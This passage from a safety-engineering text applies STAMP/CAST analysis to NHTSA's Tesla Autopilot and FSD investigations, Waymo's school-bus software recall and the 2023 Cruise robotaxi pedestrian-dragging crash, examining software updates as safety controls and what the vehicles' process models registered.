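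In another group of requests, NHTSA listed 15 of Tesla's public statements and asked whether each was accurate and whether it implied more capability than FSD has. Tesla had posted that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", and Elon Musk had posted that it "can operate in all conditions". If drivers are to enforce the limits of the domain, such statements damage the process model they need to do so. There is no evidence yet that any of the drivers in the nine crashes had read them.

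In a reconstruction, the most basic difficulty is that the same cameras both observe the road and provide the evidence that they can no longer observe it. A second kind of sensor could give independent feedback. NHTSA has asked for all the material underlying an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, because the contents are not public. In messages that Electrek published, Musk defended removing radar by saying that ordinary radar added more noise than information, although he conceded that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone.

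Tesla has also updated the detection software. It began work on one update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded that this update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The count of nine may be low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. Nobody outside Tesla can turn the count into a rate without mileage figures, which NHTSA has now requested. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about the crashes, the software changes and the radar document.

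## Analysing software updates as safety controls

In a control structure, an over-the-air update is a control action from the manufacturer to the driving software in its cars. The manufacturer receives feedback through crash reports, complaints and data from the cars. NHTSA, which sits above the manufacturer in the structure, can press for an update through a recall. In a recall, the manufacturer declares a safety defect and supplies a remedy, which can be a download instead of a workshop repair.

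This placement, like every use of STAMP terms below, is a reconstruction from documents that do not use the method.

### What changes with the software

The car that crashed near Williston in 2016 could not steer itself when its owner bought it. Herrera reports that Tesla built the car in June 2015, the owner took delivery that August, and a software upgrade enabled Autosteer in October.

The download gave the car a new control algorithm. It also made the driver's process model out of date, because in two months with a car that he always had to steer, he could not have learned where Autosteer would fail. He had to learn that from the manual, from messages on the screen or by trying the feature on public roads. Evidence about the old version also lost much of its value, because millions of uneventful miles without Autosteer do not show how safe a car is with it.

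Every later version causes the same loss of evidence, to a smaller degree. Analysts should therefore record which software each crashed car was running, and check what changed between versions before pooling their crashes. An STPA done before the update also becomes less applicable after it.

### Four kinds of unsafe update

The four kinds of unsafe control action apply to updates as well as to braking.

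| How the update is unsafe | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | A known hazard remains and no update removes it | After Williston, Tesla sent no update that kept Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic |
| Sent with a flaw | The new version creates a hazard that the old one lacked | A Waymo release of August 2025 made robotaxis drive past stopped school buses |
| Sent too late | People meet the hazard while the fix is on its way | Waymo's cars drew 12 citations before the fix had reached the whole fleet |
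| Rolled back or left incomplete | The protection is missing from some cars, or someone can turn it off | Part of Tesla's 2023 Autopilot remedy was optional and reversible |

Before calling an update late, an analyst has to establish when the manufacturer had enough feedback to recognise the hazard and how long it reasonably needed to test a fix. Testing time matters because a hurried update may itself contain a flaw. Without these two estimates, the judgement is prone to hindsight bias.

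An update can also go wrong during maintenance. *Safety hazard identification of inspection and maintenance operations for Automated Driving Systems* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2023) studies a hypothetical robotaxi fleet using Concurrent Task Analysis, which breaks an operation into the tasks of each person or machine. It lists failure to perform a system update correctly as one of eight maintenance hazards, any of which may lead staff to clear an unfit car for service. Because the maintenance crew in this fleet verifies each update before sending the car for inspection, a control structure for such a fleet needs to include the crew as a controller between the developer and the car.

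### Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering all its models with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021, at first because of eleven incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) concedes that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also says that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and chose to recall the cars to resolve the investigation.

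That reservation is relevant to a CAST analysis because a manufacturer that does not accept the regulator's diagnosis has less reason of its own to check whether the remedy works. More of the checking therefore falls to the regulator.

The update, which began with software version 2023.44.30, had five parts. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes them and raises several of the limits in the table. Two of the limits are inferences from the description: that drivers could still engage Autopilot off highways, and that suspension comes only after repeated lapses.

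| Problem | What the update changed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk. If the driver then overrides the steering, cruise control also switches off and the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold, and easy to reverse |
| Drivers use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers can still engage Autopilot there |
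| Drivers stop supervising as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after engagement | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers stop supervising during a trip | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Most of these changes strengthen the loop in which the car monitors the driver, but none prevents the driver from using Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for, which was the limit missing at Delray Beach. Tesla's recall report states that Autosteer is meant for controlled-access highways unless it is working with a separate city-streets feature, yet under the remedy the driver still decides whether a road qualifies.

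The one-pull setting addresses crashes in which the driver's own input had switched off Autosteer while cruise control stayed on. Slowing the car is a sensible form of feedback because a driver can feel it without looking at the screen, but it has little time to work. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that 43 of the 55 such crashes NHTSA examined in detail happened less than five seconds after the override.

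The setting can also cause the confusion it was meant to remove. When it is on, nudging the wheel cancels both automated steering and speed control, but when it is off, the same nudge cancels only the steering and the car keeps its speed. Two people who share a car may each expect the behaviour they are used to, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change the setting while the car was moving. There is no evidence that this has caused a crash, but an analyst should ask about the setting as well as the software version.

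### The recall query

NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the document that opened the query, reports 20 crashes in cars that had the update, none with a recorded injury. These crashes fell into the same three groups as those before the recall: nine frontal collisions, six losses of control on slippery roads and five inadvertent steering overrides.

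The twenty crashes among more than 1.8 million updated cars in about four and a half months show that the remedy had not eliminated any of the three crash types. They do not show that the update failed, because it may have prevented other crashes and there is no mileage figure to compare the count with. The six crashes on slippery roads are the weakest evidence about the update's quality, because none of its five parts dealt with grip. They raise the separate question of whether the recall was too narrow.

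Tesla also sent one update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes, but made neither part of the recall. NHTSA asks why in its query. In a recall, the manufacturer declares a defect and regularly reports to the regulator how many cars have the remedy. An update outside a recall may protect drivers equally well, but it gives NHTSA much less feedback.

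NHTSA's test results are more direct evidence than the crash count. With the cabin camera obscured, its testers found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. This suggests the update did little to improve the timing of alerts when the car could monitor the driver only through the steering wheel. The result does not cover cars whose cameras had a clear view of the driver.

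In its letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed for a proper comparison. These included weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and weekly mileage with Autopilot off. The agency also asked for counts of warnings and suspensions, any prediction Tesla had made of how many crashes each feature would prevent, and the software version in each later crash. Tesla had until 1 July 2024 to reply. A search found no closing report, so the query appears to be still open.

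### Updates to driverless fleets

A robotaxi company usually owns its cars, so it can update them without waiting for customers, and no driver has to learn how the new version behaves. But if the update is wrong, no driver is there to catch the error.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles after one of its cars had tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it. The update changed how the software responds to a collision, so that the car would stay where it was in similar circumstances. Because Cruise had already taken its driverless cars off the road, nobody was exposed to the old software while engineers prepared the update. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides, so there is no evidence from driverless service of how well the update would have worked in traffic.

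Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides a much better test because its cars kept driving. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces a fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had a feature that kept the car from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The new release changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. As a result, a Waymo waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

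Making way for a bus is normally good behaviour and better prediction is a reasonable goal, but the interaction between them created a hazard. In STAMP terms, the process model wrongly represented the bus as a vehicle trying to get past, and a rule that had caused no such trouble before turned that error into an unsafe control action. A test of the prediction software alone could easily have missed this hazard.

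The company responded quickly.

- Mid-September 2025: Waymo deploys the August release broadly.
- 22 September: Waymo's monitoring records what engineers later identify as the first such event.
- 30 October: An internal safety committee decides to send a fix outside the normal release schedule.
- 5 to 17 November: The fix reaches every affected vehicle.
- 10 December: Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix.

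Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions. When it announced the recall, it said it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, despite a request from Texas authorities, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes and that the violations continued after the recall. The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026.

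One incident under investigation shows that a safety constraint can fail even when a fix works. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on the morning of 12 January in Austin, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, but that did not make the robotaxi's action any safer.

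Waymo's recall remedy was supposed to stop the software from giving priority to moving out of the way. Nothing in the NTSB's preliminary account suggests that the car did so that morning. The car stopped and waited, then acted on bad advice from an agent. The November update had corrected one path to the hazard, but the agent, a different controller, created another. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer.

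On 6 November 2026 NHTSA also opened a recall query on the school-bus remedy. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which adds that the total count is not public.

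### The case for updates, and what delivery cannot prove

Speed and coverage are strong arguments for repairing cars remotely. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 cars, or 90% of those recalled, by its report for the first quarter of 2024. By the end of 2025 the figure was 2,007,492, or 99%. *Recall Quarterly Report 24V886* (2026) covers a Tesla recall for badly welded seat parts, which a software update cannot fix. After four quarterly reports, 15 of the 27 cars had the remedy, and the owners of the other 12 were still driving with a defect that Tesla knew how to fix. A recall of 27 cars is far too small to give a typical rate.

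Remote updates also let a manufacturer act before an investigation ends. Electrek reports that Tesla sent six updates during NHTSA's inquiry into Actually Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked car by phone app. Some crashes had involved cameras blocked by snow. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026, with about 100 reported crashes and no injuries (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)). The agency based its decision on the low speeds and minor damage, so the closure is weak evidence that the updates fixed the feature.

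The completion figures in Tesla's reports count cars that have received the update. A car can count as remedied even if its owner has never turned on the one-pull setting, and the count would be the same if the new alerts had no effect on drivers. Replacing a cracked part in a workshop recall comes close to repairing the defect, but installing new software is only the start of the repair when the defect is that drivers stop paying attention, because the remedy has to change what they do.

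### Testing whether the safety constraint is back

An analyst should first write the constraint as what the car must do on the road, without reference to the code. Waymo's car broke the constraint "The car stays stopped while a school bus is loading" on 12 January. It may well have met a constraint that describes the patch, such as "The software does not prioritise moving out of the way over waiting." A company that tests only the patch constraint can truthfully report success while its cars still pass loading school buses.

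Analysts next need to establish whether the fix was present and active in each later incident, which requires the software version, the relevant settings and any changes the manufacturer has made since. After the recall, Tesla changed the monitoring that follows engagement, so two "remedied" cars may have behaved differently. Testing the old and new versions in the same situation, as NHTSA did with the driver warnings, then shows whether the update changed the behaviour. Track tests are less useful for showing how people or other vehicles will respond.

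Comparing incidents before and after an update requires a measure of exposure. NHTSA found that most of the Waymo incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The August release was in broad use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If, purely for illustration, 40% of the incidents fell in those two months and 60% in the following twelve, the monthly rate would have dropped by three-quarters. If the rate had stayed the same, about 86% would have come after the fix. A fair comparison would count incidents per stopped school bus that the cars met, since fleet size and school holidays also affect the number of incidents.

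The number of Autopilot crashes is uncertain. NHTSA found that Tesla's remote data mostly captured crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. If Tesla's count fell after an update, it could still miss a change in less severe crashes. The counts from before and after an update also could not be compared if it changed which crashes the car reports.

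Incident rates cannot replace the study of individual incidents, because different causes call for different responses. Even after a large fall in the rate, an incident may have the old cause, which means the fix failed, or a new one that the fix never addressed. The update itself may also have caused it, as with Waymo's August release, so the analyst should look for new hazards as well as the return of the old one.

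A company can limit where its cars drive while evidence is still coming in. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An earlier recall had addressed cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). At the time of the November recall, Waymo had no final fix for the closed-lane problem, which had occurred 11 times, and it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

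Such a limit protects people whether or not the engineers have understood the fault. School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo for a similar limit, under which it would not offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. That might not have prevented the incident of 12 January, because the car had no passenger. The limit would also have had to keep empty cars off those streets.

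## Analysing a driverless car's decisions: the Cruise dragging of October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian at the junction of 5th Street and Market Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and almost immediately moved forward again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

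After the Tesla and Ford crashes, investigators had to infer what the drivers had understood. Cruise's software recorded much of its process model, so an analyst can compare what the software registered with what was on the road, except where Cruise redacted the data. Cruise's consultants at Exponent reconstructed the crash from those records. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, then examined it in two 2024 papers, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*.

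Most of the facts below come from Exponent, and most of the criticism of the design comes from Koopman. Neither used CAST, so the division into controllers, process models and unsafe control actions is a reconstruction.

### The crash second by second

The two cars had waited side by side at a red light, with the Nissan on the left and the Cruise car in the kerb lane. The pedestrian crossed from their right, on the far side of the junction. The table gives times from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

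| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car's lidar (laser sensor) detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her correctly | Slowing for the red light |
| −10 | The light turns green for both cars | 0 |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
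| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses continuous track of her | About 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
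| 0 | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to the resistance of her body | Moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel fault and begins a stop | Moving |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop | 0 |

Exponent supplies nearly all of these figures. The time of the green light and the first two speeds come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, which reads the speeds off one of Exponent's graphs.

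Exponent's report contradicts itself about when the Nissan's brake lights came on. Its summary says they came on about 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but its detailed reconstruction says 0.1 seconds after she came off the Nissan, which is 1.7 seconds later. The later time is more credible because Exponent ties it to particular video frames. It also means the Cruise car had much less warning from the brake lights than the summary implies.

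### What the software registered and what was true

The table covers the software's decisions from the time the pedestrian entered the crosswalk. It is a reconstruction from Exponent's findings and Koopman's comments on them.

| Decision | State of the process model | What was true | Feedback missing or misread | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up towards the crosswalk | She will be out of the lane before the car arrives | She was, but oncoming traffic stopped her just beyond it | Her position was correct; the model had nothing on what might go wrong next | Accelerates while a pedestrian is crossing ahead |
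| Continue past her | Neither she nor the Nissan will enter the lane | The Nissan was about to hit her | The software did not check the two predicted paths against each other | Does not slow down beside a likely collision |
| Brake | Something unidentified is in the lane | She was lying in it | Tracking had become intermittent | Brakes about half a second too late to avoid her |
| Respond to the impact | The car has hit something at its side | She was in front of it and then underneath | Lidar could see only her raised leg | Withholds the emergency stop that would have kept the car still |
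| Leave the place where it stopped | The car has not reached an acceptable stopping place | It was already in the outermost lane | The map mislabelled the edge of the lane | Accelerates with a person underneath |
| Keep going | Nobody is under the car | It was dragging her | A camera showed her legs and a wheel was slipping, but the software did not connect either with a person | Continues the pullover for too long |

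Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car worked as designed, as Autopilot had at Williston. Technicians had recalibrated the right front camera that morning after an automatic request from the car, and tests confirmed that the problem was gone.

A full analysis would also treat the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian as controllers. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) worries that the incident's shorthand has become "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", which omits the person who hit her first. There is little evidence about how the driver or the pedestrian saw the situation. Video shows the pedestrian apparently signalling to oncoming traffic and not looking towards the Nissan. The driver had still not been found when Koopman wrote, so nobody could ask why they did not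 brake.

### Three chances to avoid the first impact

Koopman argues that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian in several ways. The earliest was to approach the crosswalk more slowly. The software correctly predicted that she would clear the car's lane in time, and the car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane. A slower car would have had more time to respond when she came back.

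Koopman adds that accelerating towards her may have broken California's road rules. He says in his second paper that the vehicle code requires a car to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. But the wording quoted in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* lets a driver reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian. Whether the car broke the law is therefore less clear than Koopman suggests, but his engineering argument does not depend on it.

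The next chance came when the pedestrian stopped in front of the Nissan. From 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's, and neither did. According to Exponent, it did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other. The Cruise car moved slightly to the right within its lane and kept accelerating. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car held its speed for about a second and then sped up a little.

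Cruise employees later called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car can respond to a collision in the next lane without predicting where anyone will land, and can slow down precisely because the result is unpredictable. This reply is convincing because it requires much less of the software than the employees assumed. However, a car that brakes for every near miss beside it will sometimes brake unnecessarily and surprise the driver behind.

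Exponent calculated that the car could still have avoided contact completely if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed. That figure allows for the delay in the brakes but gives the software no time to recognise her, and Koopman accepts that a real system needs some. The actual delay was about half a second, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her. Exponent says that braking sooner could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

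Exponent also concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to recognise the danger and still brake in time. The redacted passages may explain this. Cruise went further than its consultants in a blog post announcing the findings, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her".

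The federal investigation did not settle the question either. NHTSA reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around them. Five involved collisions, and NHTSA noted that the car had taken avoiding action in every one, a description that includes slowing by 0.5 mph. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because Cruise had recalled the software and left the business, but the recall concerned what the car did after a collision.

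### How a human driver would have done

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It considered a driver reacting when the Nissan hit her, when she came off the Nissan, or when she landed in the lane. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a person landing directly ahead. Braking to a stop would take another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds.

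A driver who noticed her only when she landed could not have responded in time, because even the shortest response time is longer than the 0.78 seconds available. Neither could a driver who first reacted when she came off the Nissan.

Exponent's case is weaker for a driver who saw the Nissan hit her. The shortest response and braking times add up to 3.1 seconds, slightly more than the 2.9 seconds an unbraked car would have taken to reach her. But a braking car takes longer to get there, so it has more time to stop. By Exponent's own stopping calculation, the driver only had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, which allows a response time of 2.1 seconds. The quickest drivers in Exponent's range would just have managed it. Anyone who responded within about 2.6 seconds would have braked earlier than the Cruise car did.

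This rough calculation assumes that the driver noticed the first collision. Exponent points out that glare or the windscreen pillar might have hidden it, and that some drivers who saw it would not have reacted. Exponent's conclusion that a typical driver would have hit the pedestrian is therefore reasonable. But the force of the impact also matters, and a driver who braked a little earlier would have hit her less hard.

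*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. When the car accelerates towards the crosswalk, Exponent accepts the software's confident prediction that the lane will be clear. When the pedestrian reappears, Exponent asks whether a human could have stopped, although it calculated that an instant response by the car would have been enough. The robotaxi industry commonly promises better sensors and faster reactions than a person's, so Koopman thinks it fair to hold the car to that promise.

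Exponent and Koopman almost entirely agree about the events. Exponent asks whether a person in the same position and at the same speed could have stopped, while Koopman also asks why the car was going that fast and what a machine with its sensors could have done. CAST is closer to Koopman's approach, because the safety constraint is that the car does not hit pedestrians, even if a human driver might also have hit them. A human benchmark is more useful for deciding whether Cruise was negligent, or whether robotaxis are safe enough to license.

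The two agree about what happened next. Exponent found that an alert human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Smith describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants, which is a reason to treat its findings in favour of Cruise with care, but this finding goes against Cruise, its client.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

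After a collision, the software estimated how severe it had been and chose how to stop. Exponent explains that the estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and where. The software counted anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, even if it could not identify the object. Losing the pedestrian's position therefore changed the response, whereas losing her classification did not.

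The software located an impact using the positions it had tracked for nearby objects just beforehand. By then the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors that supplied those positions, and they detected only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and gave the collision a lower severity. This led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car searches for a place to stop at the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

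The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, in a position that met the requirement. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software kept searching for an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, despite the mistake about the impact. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes only the side-impact error.

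In CAST, that ranking matters less than the rule that allowed either error to cause harm. The software had classified what the car hit as a possible person, yet it could move the car again without anyone's approval. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* calls this a poor approach to system-level safety and argues that such a system must withstand mapping errors because they are inevitable.

### The missing model of the scene

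Koopman writes that the software "essentially forgot" that it had hit a pedestrian. In control terms, its process model was built around the objects it was currently tracking. When tracking failed, the model appears to have kept no record that a person had been a few feet away and must still be nearby. Such a record would only have had to block further movement until the software or a human could account for her, and it would not have required a better sensor.

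The car had evidence of where the pedestrian was, because a wide-angle camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman infers that the software's training data lacked images of legs protruding from under the car.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025), a study of another driving system, supports the idea that normal driving is poor preparation for crashes. The model it examined was trained only on successful driving. In simulation, the model often kept accelerating after a collision and hit things again, because it had no example of what else to do. The comparison with Cruise is limited, since Cruise's software had a procedure for collisions and the car moved because that procedure received the wrong information.

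The car stopped after 20 feet because of another mistaken inference. The pedestrian's body held back one wheel, so it no longer turned at the same speed as the others. According to Luu's detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, the car's systems treated the mismatch as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The software then entered a degraded state, a mode for malfunctioning cars, and stopped the car. Without that diagnosis, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Stopping was safe even though the process model was wrong, so an analyst who looked only at the result could wrongly credit a working safeguard rather than luck.

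Exponent says that the degraded state caused an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* points out that, under Cruise's own definitions, a car in the relevant state slows gradually. Slowing gradually may be appropriate when a sensor is faulty, but in this crash it prolonged the dragging.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Cruise later estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the estimate implies an average of 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions over that distance. The crash fits the higher end of that range better, though a single event is weak evidence of a rate. Koopman objects to using rarity as a defence at all. Severe harm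 on the roads mostly results from infrequent events, and deaths are usually counted per 100 million miles.

### The pullover and the minimal risk condition

Cruise designed the pullover to take the car out of active traffic and into a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* criticises the term because its definition does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. Koopman argues that pulling to the side of the road cannot be an all-purpose response, especially after a collision, when the car's information about its surroundings is least reliable.

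The crash supports his criticism particularly well because the manoeuvre could achieve so little. The car was already stationary in the outermost lane, with the Nissan on one side and a bicycle lane on the other, so by Cruise's own criterion it had nowhere better to go. A permanent ban on moving after a collision would also be unsafe, because staying put could be worse in other circumstances, such as a stop on a railway crossing. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* instead proposes that the car should move only once the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it.

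*Automated vehicles* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a study of what can happen after a car makes such a stop. The car may end up in a state that is not safe enough, even when the manoeuvre works as designed. The paper suggests limiting the operational design domain to places where a car can always stop with acceptable risk. That would help with tunnels or fast roads, but not in the Cruise case, because the car had stopped in an acceptable place and the danger came from leaving it.

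It is less clear why Cruise chose an immediate pullover. Before the crash, San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to clear the lane quickly in response. This is a plausible guess, and if it is right, an attempt to fix one hazard contributed to another. Exponent reviewed Cruise's justification for where its cars could pull over, but the public version of the report redacts the details.

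### What the remote staff could see and do

Cruise's remote assistants worked in Arizona, several hundred miles away. According to Koopman, they stepped in only when a car requested it and did not watch the cars continuously. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the J3016 definition, which likewise describes remote assistance as "event-driven".

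Remote assistance depends on the software detecting that it needs help. After the impact, the Cruise car contacted the remote assistants but moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping, far too soon for anyone to look at the scene. In the reconstruction, the unsafe control action is the software's command to move before the assistants could respond.

The evidence about what the staff saw is inconsistent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* says they connected live within five seconds of the impact, in the middle of the pullover. Luu's notes reproduce two internal messages from the next morning. Cruise's chief operating officer reported that the car had moved "before RA [remote assistance] connection", while an engineer wrote that the first remote session showed the car stopped beside the Nissan and then driving forward. The engineer's message carries more weight because the engineer had examined the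 session's data, whereas the executive was repeating what he had heard in a meeting. However, the data could include moments before anyone was watching.

Accounts of the three-second clip that the car sent automatically also appear to conflict. Luu says it covered the three seconds immediately after the collision, which would include the first second or so of the pullover. Koopman says it did not show the dragging.

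One remote assistant reportedly said that the pedestrian was "flung onto hood of AV". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* accepts this and concludes that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's bonnet before it ran over her. That is unlikely on Exponent's account, in which she was lying face down in the lane and the wheel reached her 0.23 seconds after the bumper did. She had been on the Nissan's bonnet a moment earlier, so the assistant may have confused the two cars, or the interviewer may have recorded the remark wrongly. Her position matters to the analysis because a person low on the ground was harder for the lidar to detect.

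The timings show that any rating remote assistance staff in Arizona gave the collision came too late to influence the car's decision to move, but another document could mislead an analyst about responsibility. According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, quoted by Quinn Emanuel, remote assistance had characterised the crash as a "minor collision", for which the designed response was a pullover. An analyst could take this to mean that a person rated the collision and the car then moved.

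It is less certain whether the staff could have cut the dragging short. The chief operating officer's message also mentioned an "e-stop", which might mean a remote command or the car's own automatic stop. Koopman thinks the dragging was well under way before the staff could have intervened. Even if they had a stop button and connected five seconds after the impact, they would have had less than a second to use it before the car began to stop on its own.

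If the software had waited, the staff would probably have kept the car still. Knowing that the car had hit a pedestrian and that they could not see where she was would have been reason enough, even if they did not know she was trapped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* recommends a brief wait of this kind, even if this blocks a lane. The wait would reduce the danger but not remove it, since a remote assistant can also give the wrong answer, as one did in Austin when a Waymo car sent a query about a school bus.

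Koopman would go further and keep a safety driver in the car while the technology is still immature. A person on board would almost certainly have felt the impact and stopped the car from moving again. It is more doubtful that a safety driver would have helped before the first impact. Exponent's response times also apply to safety drivers, and Autopilot's users often failed at the same task of watching a car that usually drives well. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver aboard.

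The pedestrian was still in danger after the car's final stop, because a rear wheel was resting on her legs and any further movement could have injured her again. Firefighters used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep it stationary while they freed her with heavy rescue tools. The staff therefore had an important role in the rescue, regardless of what they could have done a few minutes earlier.

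There is no sign that the remote staff, or anyone else working for Cruise, called the emergency services. A bystander called for help about two minutes after the crash. In the reconstruction, calling the emergency services is the one control action that the remote staff clearly did not take. The published reports do not show whether the staff had been instructed to call, or whether they assumed that somebody at the scene already had.

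## Analysing a robotaxi fleet: remote operators and failing infrastructure

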